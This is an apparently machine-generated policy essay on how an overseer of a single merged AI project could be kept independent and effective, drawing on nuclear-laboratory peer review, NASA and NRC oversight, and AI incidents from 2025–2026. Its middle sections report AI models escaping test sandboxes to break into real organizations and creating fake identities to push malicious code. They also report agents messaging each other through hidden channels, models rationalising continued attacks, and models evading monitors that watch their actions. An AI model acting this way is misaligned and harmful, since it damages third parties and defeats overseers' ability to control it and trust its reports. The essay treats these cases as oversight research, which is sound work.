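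The laboratories are also under more pressure to hurry. In February 2026 David Beck, the agency's deputy administrator for defense programs, set goals for the end of 2028, including making 60 plutonium cores a year at Los Alamos and delivering at least two novel weapons, according to Liang's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (2026). In November the agency announced that it could make a specialized weapons material for the first time in 20 years, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026).

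The holder of Beck's post also sends the laboratories their instructions for the annual assessment, according to Shalles. A director who reported a serious fault might therefore delay work that the same official wanted finished quickly. No public evidence shows that this pressure has softened an assessment, but the letters are secret, so such evidence would be hard to find.

### What would carry over to AI

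A merged AI project could easily copy some of these practices. It could let each team see the other's data, have each team test the other's model with its own methods, and send the findings to the project's director and to Congress. It could occasionally hand one team's model to the other to maintain, as the government did with the W80. If the project absorbed existing companies, the teams would start with different codes and habits, but its managers would have to resist making everyone use the same tools.

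The schedule would not carry over to AI. The full assessment took about 14 months when GAO studied it in 2006, but many of the weapons had been in service for decades, and reviewers could build on what they had learned the year before. An AI team might replace its model before such a review was finished, so the other team would have to finish its review in weeks.

AI teams would also lack a test as decisive as a nuclear explosion. For forty years, if Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about whether a design would work, they could explode it and measure the result. An AI team can test its model far more often and cheaply, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the model will behave well in situations the testers didn't think of. The National Academies observed that even nuclear explosions would have revealed few, if any, of the problems that peer reviewers found, because a successful explosion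 doesn't show how a weapon will age.

The weapons laboratories may get this kind of test back. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing on an "equal basis" with other nuclear powers, but Beck's memo four months later still listed the next steps as undecided.

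## What rival AI labs and government testers have caught

Unlike Los Alamos and Livermore, commercial AI labs normally see only what a competitor sells or publishes. In 2025 and 2026 they discovered little about each other's models directly, but one company's admission of a failure led at least one competitor, and probably three, to find similar failures in their own models. Government testers found faults in unreleased models that no competitor could have examined, but they had access only because the companies chose to give it.

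### The exchange of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. Each company temporarily relaxed some external safeguards so that the other could see how the models behaved without them, which an ordinary customer could not have done. But the models were already on sale, so any fault the testers found had reached the public.

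Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Both companies found that models trained to reason before answering better resisted attempts to get around their safety rules. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1, a general chat model, was easier to misuse. OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer when it might be wrong.

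These findings were useful but fairly modest. They are hard to link to any later change in either company's models, and an outside evaluator with the same access could have run most of the tests. The main advantage of using a competitor was that each company brought tests it had written for its own models, and the other company had not designed its models around them.

The arrangement also depended on goodwill. Earlier that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. A company can withdraw a competitor's access for commercial reasons just when the competitor has found something embarrassing.

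### One admission and the search it started

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later, according to the programmer Simon Willison's chronology of such cases (Willison (2026)).

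OpenAI's own staff had been in the best position to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they had caught an earlier escape and cleaned up the affected system, but missed another escape two days later. They shut the models down only after the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had also been exchanging messages on an internal board without the company's knowledge.

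OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching 141,006 test runs on July 23 and stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Two of the organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

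Irregular, an outside contractor that also worked for other labs, had built the tests. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic had known about the misconfiguration before Anthropic's review. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that the company notified the relevant labs in late July. Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had broken into another company, and Reuters (2026) reported that Meta blamed an error by Irregular. On September 18, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. The Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the same security problems had caused Google's case.

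OpenAI's admission led directly to Anthropic's discoveries. It probably also reached Meta and Google through the contractor they shared, but this is an inference, since neither company has explained in detail what first made it look.

None of these companies found another's incident, and they could hardly have done so, because the evidence was in private logs. They helped each other by publishing, a benefit of having several developers that a single project would mostly lose. But making the discoveries did not require a competitor's skill at building models. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the internet connections before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have revealed the problem sooner. An overseer with access to the logs could have done both.

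The episode is also an example of correlated error. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had separate staff and models, but all four relied on the same contractor and none of them caught its mistake, so it would have been badly wrong to count them as four independent checks on the testing setup.

### What only Anthropic's staff could find

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case, an incident from January. Its staff found it in August while collecting files for METR, the independent evaluator, before METR began its investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

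Anthropic changed its explanation of the original three incidents after examining them more closely. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on that reasoning. Its researchers had edited the evidence Claude Mythos 5 saw and restarted the model from several points in the transcript. The model generally kept attacking even when the edits made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing.

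In a simulation of that incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. To examine its own models, Anthropic also built tests inspired by other companies' incidents, including part of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

A competitor could not have done this work as an ordinary customer because it would have needed the private transcripts and the models without their usual safeguards. Some of Anthropic's analysis also used the models' internal activity. Another AI model would not necessarily have helped. A new monitor that Anthropic tried, which reads a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the targets were simulated.

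Anthropic responded by adding monitors that can block an action while a test is running, setting requirements for contractors, and adding pre-release tests for this kind of behavior. It also gave METR wide access to transcripts and allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators. The initial agreement was for eight weeks.

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization inside a government department, not a regulator. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it has no power to demand a model, enter a company's offices or delay a release. The institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

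By agreement with several companies, the institute often gets to test unreleased models with some of their safeguards turned off, which competitors do not. The UK government reported that the institute's testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The institute shares its findings with developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, but it is plausible that companies heeded a tester that had no power over them.

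The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. It turned off the software that normally blocks attacks and had other AI models simulate a cybersecurity exercise, so that nothing Astra did could affect a real system. Astra took unauthorized actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Customers could not easily have repeated this test on the released model, because the blocking software would have interfered.

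UK AISI gave its most important warning on December 2, 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. The institute's tests suggest that this monitoring is becoming less reliable, in some respects faster than its researchers expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

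*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics competitor about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take six minutes. It also describes a test in which researchers had models try to escape a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

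The model refused to try in 64 percent of the runs, so the 45 percent figure means that it escaped unnoticed in at most about 16 percent of all runs. The researchers tested a version without its safeguards, and the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. But an overseer relying on a similar monitor would still have good reason to worry.

Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion. It reports that models do more reasoning without writing it down as they get better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Further training can also give them more control over what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI could study causes because it controlled how the models were trained, while the institute could show that the problem affected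 more than one company's models. A single project could also study causes, but its overseer would have no other developers' models for comparison unless it could get them from abroad.

### When the tester made the mistake

The British institute also caused a serious incident. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, it ran cybersecurity tests without the developers' usual safeguards and, unlike Irregular, deliberately gave the models internet access. It found 19 cases of unauthorized action on the live internet in 122 attempts. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the test's intended limits in nine of 43 runs. The institute knew of no real harm.

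UK AISI published a report within about a week and paused its riskiest tests. By October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It responded faster and more openly than some of the companies did. But an overseer that runs dangerous tests can create the risk it is supposed to reduce, so somebody has to check its work too.

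The institute and Anthropic investigated the incident separately and published their findings on the same day in October. The institute's paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper reported similar results for other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most extreme.

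XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two investigations agreed about the behavior but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of being in a test. This disagreement matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test is not much safer. If Anthropic had been the only investigator, the public might have heard only its explanation.

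### The American center

The Commerce Department's testing center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently. It too works through voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements under President Biden, and in May 2026 the department announced similar ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the announcement later disappeared from the department's website.

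The center's best-documented success came in 2025. In September, OpenAI said the center's staff had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Other protections seemed at first to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but the staff combined the flaws with a different kind of attack and could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. Few warnings from NASA's safety panel or the nuclear safety board produced a change so quickly, although a software flaw is much cheaper to fix than a shuttle or a plutonium plant.

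There is less to say about 2026, because the center stopped publishing its research. It may have found serious faults and reported them privately.

| Fault | Who found it | What they needed | Could a competitor have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 was easier to misuse, 2025 | Anthropic | A released model with relaxed safeguards | Yes, and one did |
| Security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | The American center | Security expertise and cooperation from OpenAI | Possibly |
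| Claude models entered real systems, 2026 | Anthropic | Private test records | No |
| OpenAI agents used public wikis to communicate, 2026 | Outside researchers | Public web pages | Yes |
| Mythos 5 targeted real developers, 2026 | The British institute | Its own test records | Not by using the released model |
| Newer models evaded a monitor, 2026 | The British institute | Unreleased models with safeguards off | Only in its own models |

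### Silence and exaggeration

A company may lose customers by admitting its own faults. Google knew about the Gemini intrusions in July but told the public only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said the intrusions did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it determined that a company was real. That standard is defensible, but Google was judging its own model. Anyone relying only on what Google published would have thought its models had avoided the problem.

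Mann reported the incident in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Meta confirmed it the same day. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement brief and vague, although the company had promised a fuller account.

Outsiders with no AI company exposed some of the other cases. In September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that OpenAI's agents had exchanged thousands of messages through public wikis. Three of the four then revealed a May attack on RubyGems, a software distribution service, that OpenAI had not disclosed. Willison noted that the Wikimedia Foundation had searched its own sites and also found unauthorized activity. These outsiders could find the evidence without a frontier model or OpenAI's permission because the agents had left it in public.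 A better-contained project would leave less public evidence.

Companies may also have reasons to overstate a danger. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it said the model was so "strikingly capable" at hacking that only a small group of trusted organizations could use it. The warning was also good advertising for a company that sells capable models. One commentator asked whether OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was a marketing stunt, though Hugging Face's detailed account of the intrusion makes that hard to believe. A company's description of a rival's failure can be self-serving too. In July Anthropic listed several ways its own incidents differed from OpenAI's, most of them flattering to Anthropic, and by September it had withdrawn part of its explanation.

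### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees willing to tell them what the documents leave out. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

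The three dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, and said they feared its messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company has to protect its secrets, and an employee can mishandle them while trying to help an evaluator. But if nobody has agreed in advance what staff may say, the company decides afterward, and other employees will probably say less. Anthropic's written agreement with METR avoids some of this problem by letting employees share confidential information. Korbak is also listed as an author of OpenAI's November study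 on monitoring, for work done before leaving, so OpenAI lost someone who had been studying how to oversee its models when it fired the researchers.

Having several labs gives researchers some protection, since one who is dismissed can look for work at a competitor. If one government project employed almost everyone in the field, a researcher would risk much more by talking to its overseer.

### Two discoveries in cryptography

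On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

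This is the clearest recent case of two labs independently reaching similar results, but checking them did not require a second lab. A competent mathematician can verify a weakness once somebody explains it, so an appointed checker with the right expertise can check this kind of finding. After a briefing from the United States, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use.

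The second discovery was more useful as evidence of how hard the weaknesses were to find. Two companies found some at around the same time, so a third, perhaps in another country, may soon do the same. If only one had found any, officials might have hoped that nobody else would for years. A single project could verify its own result but would have no domestic rival to show how easily others might match it. The labs' similarity may explain the timing, since models that share blind spots may also share strengths. Because the companies published no details, outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weaknesses or used similar methods.

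The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' joint statement said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. The agency's concern is reasonable, because each additional person who knows about a weakness makes a leak more likely. But if both companies' researchers coordinated with one agency, later results from one company would be less independent of the other. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may sometimes want to keep a weakness secret for longer than the people relying on the code would.

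The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

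## Powers an overseer of a single AI project would need

The overseer of a single AI project would depend on the government running the project for its members, its money and much of its information. Congress could protect all three by law. Some of the obvious protections would have helped the four bodies, but others would not have saved them.

### Keeping the seats filled

The simplest remedy for a board that is losing members is to let them stay until the Senate confirms their successors, as the nuclear safety board's members could before 2020. That rule alone would not have preserved the board's quorum in October 2025. Thomas Summers could have stayed on with Patricia Lee, but the board would still have needed a third member serving past the end of a term. Members who stay past their terms are also vulnerable, because the President can replace them at any time by nominating someone more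 agreeable.

Congress could instead restrict the project when vacancies persist, for example by forbidding any new frontier training run once the overseer had lacked a quorum for 90 days. A President who wanted the project to continue would then have a strong reason to nominate people. But a few senators could stop the project by blocking the nominees.

Splitting appointments between the President and Congress would prevent either from emptying the board on its own. But in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court held that people appointed by Congress may investigate and report but not enforce the law. Congress could therefore appoint some members of an advisory panel, though probably not members who vote on whether to halt the project.

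Fixed terms also offer less protection than they used to. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that the Court granted this power in June 2026 and that critics warned the President could use it against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *The executive branch needs an executive* (Rogers, 2026) defends presidential control by arguing that voters can fire a President but not a commissioner. That is a serious argument for agencies that work in public, but it is much weaker for a secret AI project, because voters cannot punish a President for dismissing an overseer whose warnings they never saw.

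### Access by default

An overseer needs a deadline for answers, because a program can stall a review without refusing it, as the weapons agency did with the electrical testers at Pantex. If the law had treated ten working days of silence as consent, the agency would have had to refuse openly or hand over the documents.

If the project refused to give the overseer a document, someone outside both organizations would have to settle the dispute. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already handles secret applications, so a similar court could hear these cases. It could decide whether the document fell within the overseer's legal authority, but it would be less able to judge whether a training log mattered to safety. Even a fast court might take weeks, so the overseer should be able to read the material while the case continues.

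An AI overseer with permanent, read-only access to training records, test results and draft plans could avoid many arguments over what it may see. Such access would have been enough to find the intrusions that Anthropic discovered in its own logs in 2026. But each copy of those records would give spies another target, so the overseer's staff would probably have to work inside the project's secure buildings. Working there would make them more likely to adopt the project's assumptions.

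### Money that arrives on time

Congress rejected most of the cuts that the White House proposed for NASA in fiscal 2026, but NASA had already begun making them. The White House budget director had directed NASA to do so, according to a staff report from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. One NASA whistleblower feared that an astronaut would die within a few years.

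House Science Committee Democrats describe how a proposed budget cut can do permanent damage even if Congress later rejects it. The White House had proposed no money for the budget line behind AXIS, a planned X-ray telescope. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center could not tell the telescope's team what support it would have after September 2025. The team's proposal then failed to meet the cost and schedule requirements, and NASA rejected it. An overseer could similarly lose key staff while waiting for Congress to vote.

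Congress could give the overseer several years of funding at once, or a fixed share of the project's budget. One percent of a $50 billion project would be $500 million, about the size of the Aerospace Corporation's business in 2003. The law could also bar the project from spending its own money each year until the overseer had received its share. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers some of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates, but it still needs Congress to approve its spending. One drawback of guaranteed funding is that an overseer that cannot lose its budget has less reason to spend it carefully.

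### Technical authority

A technical authority controls a program's rules, whereas an outside overseer usually comments on how the program applies them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would set the technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick. The authority would also analyze hazards, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

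NASA's own records showed that the shuttle program needed independent oversight. The shuttle had 3,233 waivers for components whose failure could destroy it, and more than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. During Columbia's last flight, managers refused to get pictures of the damaged wing, and in effect required engineers to prove without the pictures that the crew was in danger. The board thought managers should have had to prove that the shuttle was safe.

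A technical authority that controlled the rules could have declared the foam loss of October 2002 an anomaly and demanded an explanation before the next launch. But it might not have used that power if its own engineers had also come to see foam as harmless, as most of NASA had.

NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named experts called warrant holders. They were paid from a headquarters fund and did not report to program managers. Their authority equaled a program manager's on questions of human safety. In 2006 Administrator Michael Griffin began moving the authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centers. Before a flight, the engineers would certify that the requirements were good enough, the program manager would certify that the program had met them, and the safety office would check the manager's claim. The move kept decisions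 close to people who knew the hardware but gave up some of the separation the investigators had wanted.

NASA now has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. Only the safety chief, among their leaders, has full power to suspend work that presents an unacceptable risk, according to NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary*. The Starliner waiver that nobody could explain was granted under this system.

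NASA created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, in response to the Columbia investigation. It runs its own tests and analyses on high-risk projects, drawing on specialists from across the country. The chief engineer's office funds it, and it reports outside the directorates that run the missions. It can produce new data a reviewer needs to challenge an honest mistake, but it does not make the final decisions. An AI overseer would probably need something similar even if it also had a veto.

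The White House proposed shrinking all of this NASA oversight in fiscal 2026. The budget for technical authority, which also covers part of the software checkers' work, would have fallen from $196.1 million in fiscal 2024 to $69.6 million. The engineering center would have received $10 million, mostly to support the Moon and Mars programs. NASA gave no earlier figure for the center but called the cut significant. NASA also planned to organize technical authority around missions instead of field centers, which could bring the engineers closer to the managers they are supposed to restrain.

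Congress rejected most of the cut to the larger account, though the Congressional Research Service gives no separate figure for the engineering center. According to the House Science Committee, the White House requested $462 million in fiscal 2027 for the part of the account that includes technical authority. That part had $1.09 billion in fiscal 2024.

In February 2026 NASA's safety panel set out four principles for technical authority, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). The panel said the authority should be independent of cost and schedule pressure, apply standards consistently across programs, have enough resources, and have the lasting support of NASA's leaders. Its resources and support depend on people it may have to oppose.

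### A regulator that can stop work

The mildest way to keep a project from ignoring advice is to require a written reply. The nuclear safety board has this power, but the Department of Energy accepted one of its recommendations and then didn't carry out the main part. A better law would require the project to say what it will change and by when, and would let the overseer decide whether the work is finished. The project could still miss every deadline unless the overseer could halt part of its work.

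The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can refuse a license or order a reactor to shut down, is the closest American precedent for an AI overseer with a veto. Congress created it in 1974 to take over the licensing of civilian reactors from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also been promoting nuclear power. However, the commission regulates many companies, while the AI overseer would watch only one project.

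The NRC's powers have not kept it independent. President Trump fired one of its commissioners in June 2025. He had also ordered the commission to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. That order brought back some of the conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power that Congress had tried to remove in 1974. By September 2026 the commission had reorganized itself and updated its reactor inspection system, and it was revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents.

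In July 2026 the commission proposed to stop requiring that radiation doses be kept as low as reasonably achievable. The proposal would set defined thresholds instead and sometimes let companies request higher dose limits for the public. The Energy Department was considering a similar change for its own plants. Lawmakers questioned the scale of the revisions in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They asked for the justification for each change and about the role of the commission's independent advisers.

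The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that regulators must license reactors faster because demand for electricity is rising quickly (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Nieh may well be right that some rules are slower or stricter than safety requires, and the lawmakers also supported making them more efficient. But a President who can reshape a regulator's rules can weaken the regulator without taking away its veto. An AI overseer could likewise keep its power to stop a training run while the standard for stopping one became much weaker.

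A halt can be partial. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy limited how deep each submarine could dive and how it could maneuver until independent reviewers had recertified it. An AI overseer could similarly let engineers study a model it had doubts about but forbid them to connect it to the internet or use it for AI research. Managers would be more likely to accept this than a complete shutdown, and the overseer would be more willing to order it.

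### Letting someone outside see the findings

JASON's study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam stayed secret for 35 years, so for most of that time it could not inform public debate. Much of an AI overseer's work would also have to be secret, but the overseer could still send every finding to the project's director and to congressional staff with security clearances at the same time. Officials could add comments but not change the text, as with the weapons laboratories' annual letters.

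The overseer could also publish a short summary of how many requests the project had refused and how many findings were still open. It should include an overall judgment as well as the numbers. *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen et al., 2005) warned that judging NASA's repairs one at a time could leave a misleading "impression of accomplishment". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets staff formally record their disagreement with a decision, and lawmakers asked to see those records. An AI overseer could give the project's employees a similar channel.

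More readers would increase the risk of leaks, and few congressional staff could evaluate a dispute about a training method. But they could still help by noticing, for example, that the project had refused ten requests in a month and asking why.

### Computing power, staff and models

An AI overseer would need a large budget for tests. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million tasks would take about three million tests without a failure. If each test were a long task costing $10, testing one version of one model would cost $30 million. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 to expand AI work through the American testing center, according to Federal Budget IQ.

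If the overseer had to borrow the project's computers, managers could delay its tests whenever they were busy. The law could reserve, say, 5 percent of the project's computing power for the overseer to use whenever it chose. The tests could run at the project's site, so that nobody had to copy the model elsewhere, but the developers should not be able to see them.

Staff would be harder to reserve. Someone qualified to check a frontier model could earn far more by building one, so the overseer would have to pay about what the project pays. To do so, it could hire through a research center such as the Aerospace Corporation, whose employees are not civil servants. A merger would also help slightly by eliminating the companies that now bid for the same people. Barring reviewers from joining the project for several years after they leave the overseer would make them more independent, but it would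 discourage good candidates, who would have almost nowhere else to go.

The overseer might need its own models too, because a copy of the project's model would tend to miss the same faults. It could keep the last models the separate labs built before the merger, but these would soon fall behind. A cheaper and more promising option is to train small models with deliberate faults, such as a hidden loyalty to one person, and see whether the project's tests detect them. This would measure how often the tests miss a known fault, which is almost impossible to learn from real accidents. But the results might not hold for much larger models.

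If the overseer trained a frontier model to gain the practical knowledge a rival lab has, it would become a second developer, with its own methods to defend and a model that someone else would have to check. Funding two competing teams under a separate overseer would be more honest.

### Comparing the proposals

Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 proposal is the most detailed of those discussed earlier and the only one with a board designed for a single government project. Amodei's 2026 plan would apply to separate companies, but its central power could also apply to a merged project.

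| | Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Amodei's plan | The existing American center |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | One government project | Separate AI companies | Separate AI companies |
| Access | The same as contractors on site | Testing by qualified third parties | Voluntary agreements |
| Power to stop work | A supermajority must approve each stage | A government agency can block or withdraw a model | None |

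Hastings-Woodhouse's board would be appointed like the nuclear safety board, but empty seats would be even more damaging because its votes would require a supermajority. The law would need to specify whether the project must stop if a vacancy prevents a vote, since officials might otherwise claim that it could continue without the vote.

Amodei models the agency in his plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has a single head, so it can act quickly and cannot lose a quorum. But if the President also ran the AI project, one person could overrule both the agency's head and the project's director. The outside testers would then be more independent than the agency, provided that they could publish their findings and the project did not choose or pay them.

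### The case against a veto

Strong oversight powers would slow the project down. If Hastings-Woodhouse's board took two weeks over each of its three votes before staff could use a model, and work stopped while it deliberated, a project that built a new model every six months would lose almost a quarter of its time. Reviewers who followed the work daily could decide faster, but some delay is unavoidable if the board is to review models rather than approve whatever it receives.

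A veto can also blur responsibility, because managers may blame the overseer that approved the model if something goes wrong. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that extra layers of protection add complexity and are not always the best choice. Congress could reduce the risk of blurred responsibility by having the overseer state only that it does not object, while the project's director signs a separate statement that the model is safe.

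The most worrying objection to a veto is that it gives officials a reason to weaken the body that holds it. A President who thinks China is about to take the lead will not want a board to stop the American project for a month, and may fire its members or rewrite its rules. Withholding the veto would not protect the body much either, since officials also tried to close JASON and cut the software checkers' budget, although neither group could stop a project.

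Letting the President openly overrule a halt is one way to lower the stakes. The overseer could stop work for up to 14 days, and the President could end the halt sooner by signing an order that gives reasons and sending it to congressional leaders within a day. A President determined to take the risk could still proceed, but would not have to destroy the overseer to do so, and the overseer would still be there to examine the next model.
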